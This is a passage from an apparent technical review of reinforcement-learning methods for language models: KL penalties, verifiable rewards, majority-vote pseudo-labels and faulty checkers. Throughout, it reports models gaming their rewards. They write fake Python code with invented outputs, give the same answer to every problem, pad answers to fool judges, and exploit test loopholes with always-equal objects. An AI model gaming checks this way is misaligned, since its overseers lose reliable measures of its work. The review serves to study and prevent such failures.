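For the smaller Pythia model, no fixed value of b matched the resets. Ackermann and colleagues think that long training between resets leads the model to "flat" regions, where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward, and that the reward model is more accurate there. In their measurements, the gradient jumped after each reset. Once the reward leveled off, the gradient and the reward model's error shrank together.

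The advantage did not hold on a broader set of instructions, where resets did 0.5 points better than a well-tuned fixed penalty on the smallest model but 0.5 and 3.6 points worse on two larger ones.

Huang and colleagues offer a different explanation that applies even when every reward is correct. Their basic training method raises an answer's score partly in proportion to how often the model already gives it, so a common, fairly good answer can gain faster than a rarer, better one. The average reward then rises while the best answer becomes so rare that it hardly ever appears during training.

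They construct an example in which this makes training take exponentially many steps, even though the initial model gives the best answer at least a sixth of the time. A penalty on distance from a fixed reference doesn't prevent this, because a penalty weak enough to allow a nearly perfect result pulls the model back only after it has almost stopped giving the best answer. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty and make a small, safe improvement. The proofs cover simplified models, so it remains open whether this process caused the stalls that ProRL was meant to fix.

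### Training without the penalty

Many developers have dropped the KL penalty when a program can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point, so the penalty is unnecessary. Its training rewarded the model by comparing its answers with the correct ones, which avoids the errors of a learned reward model. The trained model scored 50 points on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model had scored 47 after twice as many training steps.

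DAPO shows that training can succeed without the penalty, but it doesn't show that removing the penalty helped. It attributes the rise from 30 to 50 points to five other changes and doesn't test the penalty separately. DeepSeek's run, which used a penalty and regular resets, came close to the same score.

More direct tests have produced conflicting results. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Skywork-OR1 team found that the penalty kept its model too close to the reference and made its mathematics scores level off. This conflicts with the NVIDIA team's argument that the penalty is useful for models that can already reason, because Skywork's model, a larger relative of NVIDIA's, was one of them. The strength of the penalty could explain some of the disagreement. In *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), b = 0.001 did not reduce the model's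 ability, while b = 0.1 lowered its score by more than five points.

The quality of the reward matters too. Ackermann and colleagues trained models on school mathematics problems, using either a rule-based check or another language model to judge answers. They also tried gradient regularization, which penalizes large gradients to steer training toward flat regions without tying the model to a reference. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

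| Reward and model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With rule-based checks, the KL penalty did not help, and it made the smaller model eight points worse. With a model as judge, the larger model's accuracy fell almost to zero without the penalty. The judge was given the correct answer but still gave high scores to wrong answers padded with brackets and HTML tags. Gradient regularization did best in all four cases, which suggests that there are other ways to avoid such failures besides staying near the reference.

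Checking answers does not entirely remove the problem. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that with a small b, GRPO tended to produce very short answers, sometimes with no reasoning, that still earned a reward.

Some of the penalty's apparent harm to performance may also come from how developers implement it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) shows that GRPO's standard implementation does not follow the gradient of the intended penalty. Training with the correct gradient raised scores, in relative terms, by about 6% on mathematics problems like those in training and 19% on science questions.

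Even with the correct gradient, smaller values of b gave better results when the model trained on its own latest answers. Large projects often save time by letting slightly older copies of the model write the answers. Shah and colleagues found that training this way could become unstable without a penalty and that b = 0.005 kept it stable. This may be why developers still disagree about whether to use the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues note that the teams behind GLM-4.5 and Olmo removed it, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

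## Checked answers against majority votes as the training reward

A KL penalty limits how far a language model moves from its reference, but it contains no information about which answers are right. That information can come from an outside check, such as comparing the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with a reference answer, running generated code against a test suite, or passing a proof to a proof checker. Training on the results is known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and it brings in fresh ground truth with every checked answer. But somebody has to supply the reference answers and the tests, so researchers have tried replacing the check with a majority vote among the model's own answers.

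### Rewarding the answers that pass

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, set out the usual procedure. A checker gives each of the model's answers to a prompt a reward r of 1 or 0, and GRPO then computes each answer's advantage,

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that prompt. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

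If three out of ten answers pass, each of the three gets an advantage of 1.53 and each of the others gets −0.65. If only one passes, its advantage is 3, so rare successes have the most influence. When all ten pass or all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no effect.

### Replacing the check with a vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, trains a model without reference answers. The model writes 64 answers to a question, and the most common final answer becomes the pseudo-label. The model then trains on 32 of those answers, with a reward of 1 for each that agrees with the pseudo-label and 0 for the others. The questions came from the benchmarks, so the model practiced on the test questions without seeing the reference answers.

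| Accuracy before and after TTRL | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 55.8% → 83.2% | 33.2% → 37.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model did more than learn to repeat its original votes. After it trained on AMC, a set of competition problems, its single answers were over 20 percentage points more accurate than its majority answers had been at the start.

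On AIME 2024, only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first majority answers were right, but 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit". The model's wrong answers varied so much that the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the total. Most wrong answers therefore differed from the majority answer and correctly received zero reward, even when the majority answer was also wrong.

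The 92% figure overstates the quality of the rewards. When the majority vote is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer, and every right answer gets 0.

### One prompt with a wrong majority

Suppose a model gives the wrong answer 12 half the time, the right answer 15 in 30% of cases, and various other wrong answers in the remaining 20%. Ten typical answers would get these advantages:

| Final answer | Number of answers | Advantage with a check | Advantage with a vote |
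|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | −0.65 | +1 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | +1.53 | −1 |
| Others (wrong) | 2 | −0.65 | −1 |

Suppose each round of training multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5 and leaves the relative odds of the other answers unchanged.

| Round | Right answer, with a check | Right answer, with a vote | Wrong answer 12, with a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 50% |
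| 1 | 39% | 24% | 60% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% | 88% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% | 98% |

When a majority vote sets the reward, a wrong answer that leads the vote is rewarded, and its lead grows. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a model whose likeliest answer is wrong from an unlucky sample in which the likeliest answer loses the vote. Sampling more answers fixes only the second problem. In the example, where the likeliest answer is wrong, the right answer wins about 15% of votes held among 16 answers but only about 3% of those held among 64, so the larger vote gives the wrong label more reliably.

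### Where voting works and where it collapses

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) used the same kind of reward on larger training sets and tested the model on separate competition problems. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared more models and subjects. *Co-rewarding* (2025) compared its own method with majority voting. In most cases, performance either never improved or eventually fell.

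| Study | Model | Training problems | Result with majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 919 from past AIME contests | About as good as with true rewards |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12,000 from MATH | As good at first, then collapse after more than two passes through the data |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 17,398 harder ones from DAPO | Peak at 400–600 steps, then decline |
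| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024 in mathematics or science | Improvement |
| Rahman and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 in science | Temporary gain, then collapse after 500 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Mathematics | No improvement |
| *Co-rewarding* | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH | Sharp decline |

In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, the score with majority-vote rewards peaked at about 75% of the final score with true rewards, which kept rising. Each step used 16 problems, so the decline began after the model had seen 6,400 to 9,600 problems, well before it had to repeat any. A KL penalty with b = 0.001 did not prevent the decline.

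The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. By then, the model was writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem, which earns a perfect score because the answers always agree. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also notes that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every mathematics problem.

TTRL's small test sets may explain why it avoided this failure. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on it. They think the model soon settles on one answer per problem, so all its answers get the same reward, the advantages become zero and training effectively stops. A large dataset keeps supplying problems on which the model's answers still differ, and the easiest way to make them match may be to give the same answer to every problem.

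Two changes made training on DAPO more stable. One was to take all the majority labels from the source model before training and never update them, which led to about the same performance as voting. The other was to train on only the easiest third of the problems, judged by how often the source model's answers agreed. Training on this subset ran for three passes without collapse and reached scores comparable to those from true rewards on the full dataset. Stopping near the peak also works, but finding the peak requires some labeled problems.

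Rahman and colleagues' experiments with wrong labels suggest that the number of wrong labels isn't the main problem. They replaced the reference answers to some questions with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In mathematics and science, Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the labels wrong, while Llama models got worse once 50% were wrong. The wrong labels stayed fixed during training and the rest were correct, so the model could not get a perfect score by giving the same answer to every question.

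Better training beforehand can also make majority voting work as a reward. Rahman and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, and training on majority votes then improved it modestly. The gain was much larger when they first trained the model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Fine-tuning on the same problems with the reasoning removed did not help, even after the mathematical training.

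### Rewarding confidence

Another way to avoid outside checks is to reward the model for answers it is confident in. This is close to Tent's objective, except that the model learns from text it wrote instead of images it received. Rahman and colleagues tested one such reward, self-certainty, and saw performance collapse in every setting they tested.

Shorter comparisons have been more favorable. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects results for INTUITOR, which uses self-certainty as its reward. Across six models, INTUITOR achieved 76% to 111% of the improvement that true rewards produced. As with Tent, however, early gains do not rule out a later collapse.

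### Why wrong votes can still help

Wilson and colleagues attribute the success of voting to the effect prompts have on one another during training, which the single-prompt example leaves out. GRPO adds up the gradients from a batch and makes one change to weights that all prompts share. With 64 to 128 prompts in a batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that prompt.

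The effect of wrong votes therefore depends on how their errors add up. Suppose B vectors have a typical length s and an average cosine ρ between pairs. The squared length of their sum is

Bs²(1 + (B − 1)ρ).

If ρ is zero, the vectors point in unrelated directions and the length of their sum grows only as the square root of B. If ρ is positive, the length eventually grows in proportion to B. Gradients from true rewards share a direction, so they add up faster than unrelated errors do.

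The table shows the size of the combined error relative to the combined true gradient. It assumes that half the votes are wrong, that each error has the same length as a true gradient and is perpendicular to the true update, and that the true gradients have an average cosine of 0.02.

| Prompts in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρ = 0) | Errors that share a direction (ρ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
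| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.50 |

Larger batches remove unrelated errors, but shared errors level off at half the size of the true gradient. In Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.022 between true gradients on prompts where the majority was right. The average cosine between the errors from voting was at most 0.0004, no more than they would expect from random rewards.

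They also compared several rewards on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The last column gives the estimated cosine between each reward's update and the true one with unlimited prompts, where 1 means the same direction. Sampling error can push estimates slightly above 1.

| Reward | Share of rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True rewards, some reversed at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
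| True rewards, some reversed according to answer length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| True rewards, more reversed according to answer length | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Learned reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| Self-certainty, adjusted for answer length | Not applicable | 0.97 |

At the same error rate, random errors were harmless and errors that followed a rule were very damaging. Wilson and colleagues conclude that self-generated labels can replace checked answers, however often the labels are wrong, if the errors are specific to individual prompts. By this criterion, majority voting should do badly on subjects with widespread misconceptions, where many answers contain the same mistake.

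#### Some wrong majorities become right

Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps with majority votes as the reward, then tested it on 134 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. Training corrected 13 of those (20%), compared with the 7% expected from drawing new samples, and only 3 of the 68 correct majority answers became wrong. Training on other problems therefore helped the model on these, although 53 of the wrong majority answers remained wrong.

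True rewards still did better.

| Accuracy on MATH-500 | Gain from voting | Gain from true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Single answers | 23.7 points | 26.2 points |
| Majority of 64 answers | 2.6 points | 9.9 points |

Voting achieved 90% of the gain in single-answer accuracy that true rewards did, but only about a quarter of the gain in majority accuracy, which ended at 77.2% with voting and 84.5% with true rewards. Voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently. Doubling the number of prompts per batch didn't close the gap in a test after ten steps, so errors that average out within a batch can't fully explain it. Errors in successive updates pointed in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.03, and accumulated faster than random errors would.

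### How far the findings conflict

The main difference is training length. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 prompts, or about 6,700 prompts, which is close to where Shafayat and colleagues' model began to decline. The variety of the voting model's output began to rise sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyze what happened next.

Batch size may matter too. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the shared part of the true gradient starts to dominate in batches of about 40 to 70 prompts, depending on the model. Shafayat and colleagues used only 16 prompts per step, so errors had less chance to cancel.

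The collapse is also consistent with Wilson and colleagues' criterion. If a model habitually gives the same answer to every problem, all prompts share that error, so larger batches would not remove it. Their measurements show that neither the original model nor the model after 20 steps had such an error, but do not rule out one developing later.

The results for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct are harder to reconcile. Wilson and colleagues found that voting and true rewards initially push the model in the same direction, while Rahman and colleagues found that voting did not improve it. The useful signal may be weak in this model, where even two batches with true rewards agreed poorly, with a cosine of 0.37 compared with 0.84 in Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Most of the evidence for voting comes from Qwen models, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that rewards unrelated to correctness can also improve those models.

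The two groups also differ on labels from the source model. Shafayat and colleagues found that these labels worked as well as updated votes and were more stable. Wilson and colleagues found that after 20 steps they were nearly as accurate as current labels (33% versus 35%) but provided only 63% of the useful part of the true update, versus 98% for current ones. Both findings can be true if fixed labels act as an anchor, slowing training but keeping the target from changing with the model. Wilson and colleagues measured a single update, so their result doesn't show that a long run with fixed labels would end up worse.

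### Filtering generated data

A check can also filter the generated examples for a training set. The model then learns to imitate every example that passes, and the rejected examples do not affect training.

Suppose 60% of the generated labels are right, and a filter keeps 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. The share of right labels rises to 82%. A filter that kept half of each would leave it at 60%. *Beyond Model Collapse*, by Feng and colleagues (2024), analyzes imperfect filters for classification. Sheen and Zhou (2026) write in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* that Feng's paper shows these two acceptance rates determine whether training can reach the best possible classifier. They also cite it among studies in which filtered generated data did much better than unfiltered data, and sometimes better than the full human-written dataset.

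#### A stricter filter is not always better

Sheen and Zhou study linear regression. A model estimated from real data generates new labels and adds random noise to them, and a perfect checker accepts a label only if it is within δ of the true value. A simplified case with one number shows why the noise can help. The true value is 1, the model's estimate is 0.4, and the checker accepts anything between 0.8 and 1.2. The generated answers follow a bell curve around 0.4.

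| Standard deviation of the generated answers | Share accepted | Average accepted answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003% | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 2.3% | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 15.7% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 13.3% | 0.99 |
| 5 | 3.2% | 1.00 |

With too little noise, almost no answers pass the checker. More noise lets the model produce answers near the truth, which the checker then selects, but too much noise wastes most attempts.

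When inputs vary and the noise is small compared with the model's errors, the labels that pass are mostly ones the model already had nearly right, so training on them teaches it little. Tightening the filter can even increase the error when developers retrain only some of the weights, because fewer examples pass and errors in the frozen weights still affect both which examples pass and the model's accuracy. When all the weights can change and δ is small compared with the noise, repeated rounds reduce the original error geometrically, provided enough examples pass. The filter then supplies true information, but only by accepting or rejecting labels the model proposes.

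#### Code models that review their own code

Weak filters are much less effective. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) trained four code-writing models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, a filter selected 5,000 programs for training. The outside filters checked that a program compiled, or that it wasn't too short or repetitive. The self-review filters selected programs that were most predictable to the model or that it rated "good" instead of "bad". The table shows accuracy on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems with tests, and gives the better filter of each type.

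| Model | Before | No filter | Outside filter | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 9.8% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% | 13.4% |

Every model got worse with every filter. Self-review did best for three of the four models, although Song and colleagues conclude that stable training needs outside verification. Self-review had an advantage because it chose the best quarter of 20,000 programs, while the compilation filter accepted every program that compiled. None of the outside filters tested whether a program solved the problem. In Qwen2.5-Coder's last round, the compilation filter raised the share of accepted programs that ran from 33% to 90%, but a program that runs can still give the wrong output.

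The paper's argument against self-review gets stronger over time. If a reviewer gives the same score to everything the model tends to write, filtering by that score leaves the distribution of outputs unchanged. The model's ratings of its own output moved in that direction, rising while its benchmark scores fell.

A model also doesn't necessarily get better at judging solutions as it gets better at solving problems. Chen and colleagues trained three models on mathematics with checked answers, then asked them to judge another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy as a judge barely changed (from 45.6% to 46.0%), the middle one's fell from 59.8% to 55.2%, and the largest one's rose from 64.5% to 68.8%. Training them directly to judge their own answers brought all three above 62%, but this required reference answers to determine which judgments were right.

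### Answers that a check never sees

A check evaluates only the answers that the model writes. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 answers, all of them fail 85% of the time, and the model then learns nothing from the problem. At a success rate of 0.1%, all 16 fail 98% of the time. Rahman and colleagues therefore used only problems that the model solved at least once but not every time in 16 attempts. Their smaller models never solved the graph problems, so they used only larger models for those experiments.

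Checks can also reduce the variety of answers. In *NOVA* (2026), Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard model a system that saves every output that passes a check and retrains to favor the saved outputs. Suppose two correct outputs are equally likely at first, but the system finds only one of them. If each round of retraining multiplies the relative odds of the saved output by e^0.5, after ten rounds that output will be about 148 times as likely as the other. The other may then never appear, although it would have passed the check.

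An anchor to the original output distribution prevents this extreme imbalance. If the anchor has a quarter of the weight placed on staying close to the latest model, the saved output never becomes more than 7.4 times as likely as the other. The anchor cannot introduce outputs that neither the original distribution nor the current model can produce, so those have to come from another source, such as human experts.

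Voting can also penalize correct answers when a question has more than one, the case that *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses. If 40% of the model's answers give one correct solution and 35% give another, the vote rewards the first and penalizes the second. A check that recognizes both would reward them equally.

RLVR in mathematics usually checks only the final result, not the reasoning that led to it. Rahman and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on eight mathematics problems with true rewards. It reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302. Llama improved less on new problems, and many of its correct answers came with reasoning that did not support them, which suggests that it had partly memorized the results.

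Many tasks have no automatic check. A test suite can assess a sorting function, but most essays and business decisions have no equivalent. For those tasks, developers have to rely on human judgments, learned reward models or the model's own evaluations.

A checker needs to become more accurate as new discoveries get rarer. Suppose half of a model's outputs are wrong and only one in 1,000 is both correct and new. A checker that accepts 1% of wrong outputs would let in five errors for every new discovery, even if it never rejected a correct output.

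## Correcting a faulty checker with occasional true checks

Automatic checks make mistakes too. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, cite an audit in which mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of correct rewrites of the reference answer, depending on their settings. In programming, an attacker found wrong patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled software repair tasks. If a correct check is too expensive to run on every answer, a developer could train with a faulty one and use the correct one occasionally. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested how often the correct check would be needed.

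### Adding known errors to a correct checker

They trained two language models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums of three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the exact answer, so they could add errors to the checker used in training and still measure the model's true accuracy. Each run had 500 steps. At each step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems.

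Some of the errors were random, meaning the checker reversed its verdict with a fixed probability regardless of the answer. Others were systematic and depended on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. A model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors, but its answers don't affect the probability of random ones.

The table gives accuracy on 500 new problems after training.

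| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
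| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic rejections of right answers mostly slowed learning. OLMo was still 13.5 points behind after training with half of its right answers rejected, so a model may not catch up within a fixed training budget. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misidentify its answers' language. Both then improved at arithmetic.

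When the checker accepted answers close to the truth, nearly all wrong answers passed by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so most advantages were zero and learning plateaued. The model doesn't necessarily lose its ability. Given 16 attempts per problem, the Qwen model trained with "Certainly" solved 90.0%, compared with 91.0% for the one trained with a correct checker.

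**Collapse.** The models trained with "python" inserted the word, wrote something that looked like Python code, and then made up its output. For the sum above, one such answer was −33.054, while the correct answer is 79.637.

### Why the error rate is a poor guide

The "python" checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start of training, yet it did the most damage. The checker that rejected English began by rejecting almost every right answer but only caused a delay.

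Egashira and colleagues also halved the range of the checker that accepted nearby answers, so that it accepted wrong answers only above the correct value or only below it. This checker made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of answers, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. They suggest that one-sided errors push the model toward consistently overestimating or underestimating.

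What matters more is whether the feature that triggers the error tends to come with right answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger t,

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain t,

where A* is the advantage an answer would get from a correct checker. Suppose five of ten answers are right, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in three right answers and one wrong one has C = 0.5. A phrase that appears only in one wrong answer has C = −1. A checker that accepts everything containing either phrase would wrongly accept one of the five wrong answers, so the two error rates are the same.

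To test the measure, they trained about 60 OLMo models, each with a different three-word trigger. Four of them show the pattern.

| Trigger | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Triggers correlated with correct reasoning led to a plateau even when they were rare at first, because training on right answers also made the triggers more common. A trigger correlated with wrong answers tended to disappear if it was rare but caused collapse if it was common. The model trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of solving the problem.

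Conditional advantage is easier to use for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because the estimate required 10,240 answers whose correctness was known, and a developer would also have to guess which features trigger errors.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to audit a checker without any answers from the model. The researchers write test answers of known quality, then measure how often the checker scores the worse of two answers higher and whether its scores are too high or too low on average. In their experiments, the model had to explain why a software access rule allowed or blocked a request. One checker did not penalize irrelevant reasons, so it overrated padded explanations and scored the worse answer higher 21% of the time. Training with this checker lowered the model's true score from 0.731 to 0.667, while the checker's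 score reached 0.940. The audit predicted the kind of failure in repeated experiments, but the amount of damage varied.

### Where the earlier theory breaks down

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion. Let J be the share of right answers that the checker accepts (the true-positive rate) minus the share of wrong answers it accepts (the false-positive rate). If p is the share of the model's answers that are wrong, their simplest model of GRPO gives

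dp/dt = −ηJp²(1 − p)²/σ,

where η is the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only J can change the sign, so wrong answers die out whenever J is above zero. A lower J just makes this take longer. Rad and colleagues confirmed the turning point at J = 0 by training a model on Python problems with randomly altered rewards.

The derivation assumes every wrong answer is equally likely to pass the checker. But with a "python" trigger, a wrong answer passes if and only if it contains that word.

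Suppose a model calculates 99% of the time and gets 20% of those sums right. The other 1% of the time it writes fake code, which is always wrong but always passes the checker. Each round of training multiplies each method's share by e^r, where r is its average reward, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. For simplicity, the model never gets better at calculating.

| Round | Answers with fake code | Answers that pass | Answers that are right | J |
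|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 19.8% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 20% | 36% | 16.0% | 0.76 |
| 6 | 55% | 64% | 9.0% | 0.39 |
| 10 | 97% | 97% | 0.6% | 0.03 |

J stays above zero throughout, but accuracy falls almost to zero. Rad and colleagues allow the error rates to change during training, but the prediction still fails here. Calculating earns an average reward of 0.2 and fake code earns 1, so fake code spreads even though the checker accepts every right answer.

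Real models get better at calculating, so the outcome depends on whether they learn to calculate faster than they learn to exploit the checker. To exploit it, a model must first find the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the trigger, "python", during training, so it learned as if the checker were correct.

### True checks at regular steps

Egashira and colleagues then alternated the faulty checker with a correct one. In the plateau cases, using the correct checker once every 10 steps mostly removed the problem and left only a delay. This required 12,800 true checks over a full run instead of 128,000. In the collapse case, using the correct checker once every 10 steps only slowed the decline slightly, while using it once every two steps prevented the decline.

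In most cases, the model kept using the trigger despite the true checks, and the faulty checker still ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. The model learned to combine the trigger with correct reasoning. Once every answer passes the faulty checker, training steps that use it have almost no effect, and the model learns only from the steps that use true checks. Training then works much as it would with a correct checker, except that most of the steps are wasted.

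This explains the plateau cases, since a model can write "Certainly" and still calculate. With "python", the faulty steps do harm before they lose their effect, because they reward the model for replacing calculation with fake code. In the invented example, a true check every 10 steps lowers the average reward for fake code from 1 to 0.9, and a true check every 2 steps lowers it to 0.5. The loop gain for fake code stays above 1 until the fraction of the model's calculations that are correct exceeds this average reward, so a model that starts at about 20% accuracy has a much better chance of reaching 50% than 90% before fake code takes over.

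A related experiment fits this explanation. When "python" triggered a false acceptance only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the model stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally.

More data from the faulty checker could not replace the true checks. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong, so no method that relies only on this record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also risking right answers. The paper shows that audits with true labels can reduce accepted errors and preserve right answers, provided their effect on training outweighs the faulty checker's pull toward errors.

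### Beyond arithmetic

Egashira and colleagues saw broadly the same patterns with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but the boundary between plateau and collapse was less stable. With the instruction-tuned model, a checker that accepted nearby answers usually caused a collapse. The tests all used one kind of arithmetic and errors designed by the experimenters, so the intervals of 10 and 2 steps are not general rules.

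Checkers that people use in practice also have exploitable errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which a language model judge wrongly accepted stock opening phrases. By the end of the run, 94% of the trained model's outputs were "Thought Process:".

Errors in ordinary test suites can be much less harmful. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python exercises, using either the original tests (about three per exercise) or about 100 extra ones. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, and about half of the suspect programs they rewarded were wrong. Yet the model trained with the original tests was only 0.2 points less accurate on new exercises than the one trained with the extra tests, and the share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow.

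These errors were systematic, since the same wrong program passed every time. But they seem to have had no common trigger that the model could use across exercises, and the untrained model already made the same mistakes. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might still find something to exploit.

#### Returning to the faulty checker

The closest test of true checks in programming used them in one long block. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model with tests that had three known loopholes. One loophole let a program pass by returning an object that compared as equal to any expected answer. After 180 steps, 40% of the model's programs exploited a loophole.

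Switching to a correct set of tests cut cheating to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%. After 80 steps, the experimenters switched back to the faulty tests, and cheating reached 25% in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. Throughout the true checks, the model could still explain the loopholes when asked. The checks had reduced the cheating without removing the knowledge behind it, so ending them once the model seems to have recovered would be risky.

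### Choosing which answers to check

Egashira and colleagues applied true checks to whole training steps. A developer could instead apply them to individual problems, but would then have to choose which ones. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied this choice in mathematics by obtaining correct answers for 20% of the problems and using majority votes for the rest. The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks.

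| Training labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| 20% true, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20% true, where votes mislead most | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20% true, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All true | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Random labels helped little, and training still collapsed. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found a similar weakness in random audits, most of which covered items that the checker had already judged correctly.

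To find the most misleading votes, Wang and colleagues measured the distance between the advantages from true labels and those from votes. This distance is zero when the majority is right. In the earlier example, where five of ten answers were 12 and three were the correct answer, 15, the distance is 5.75, close to the maximum of 6.3.

Calculating the distance requires the correct answer, so a developer can't use it to decide which answers to buy. CARE, the paper's practical method, predicts the distance from features such as the model's internal signals and the spread of its answers. It also keeps only the unlabeled problems whose votes it predicts are most reliable. This filtering may explain why CARE did better than choosing by the true distance.

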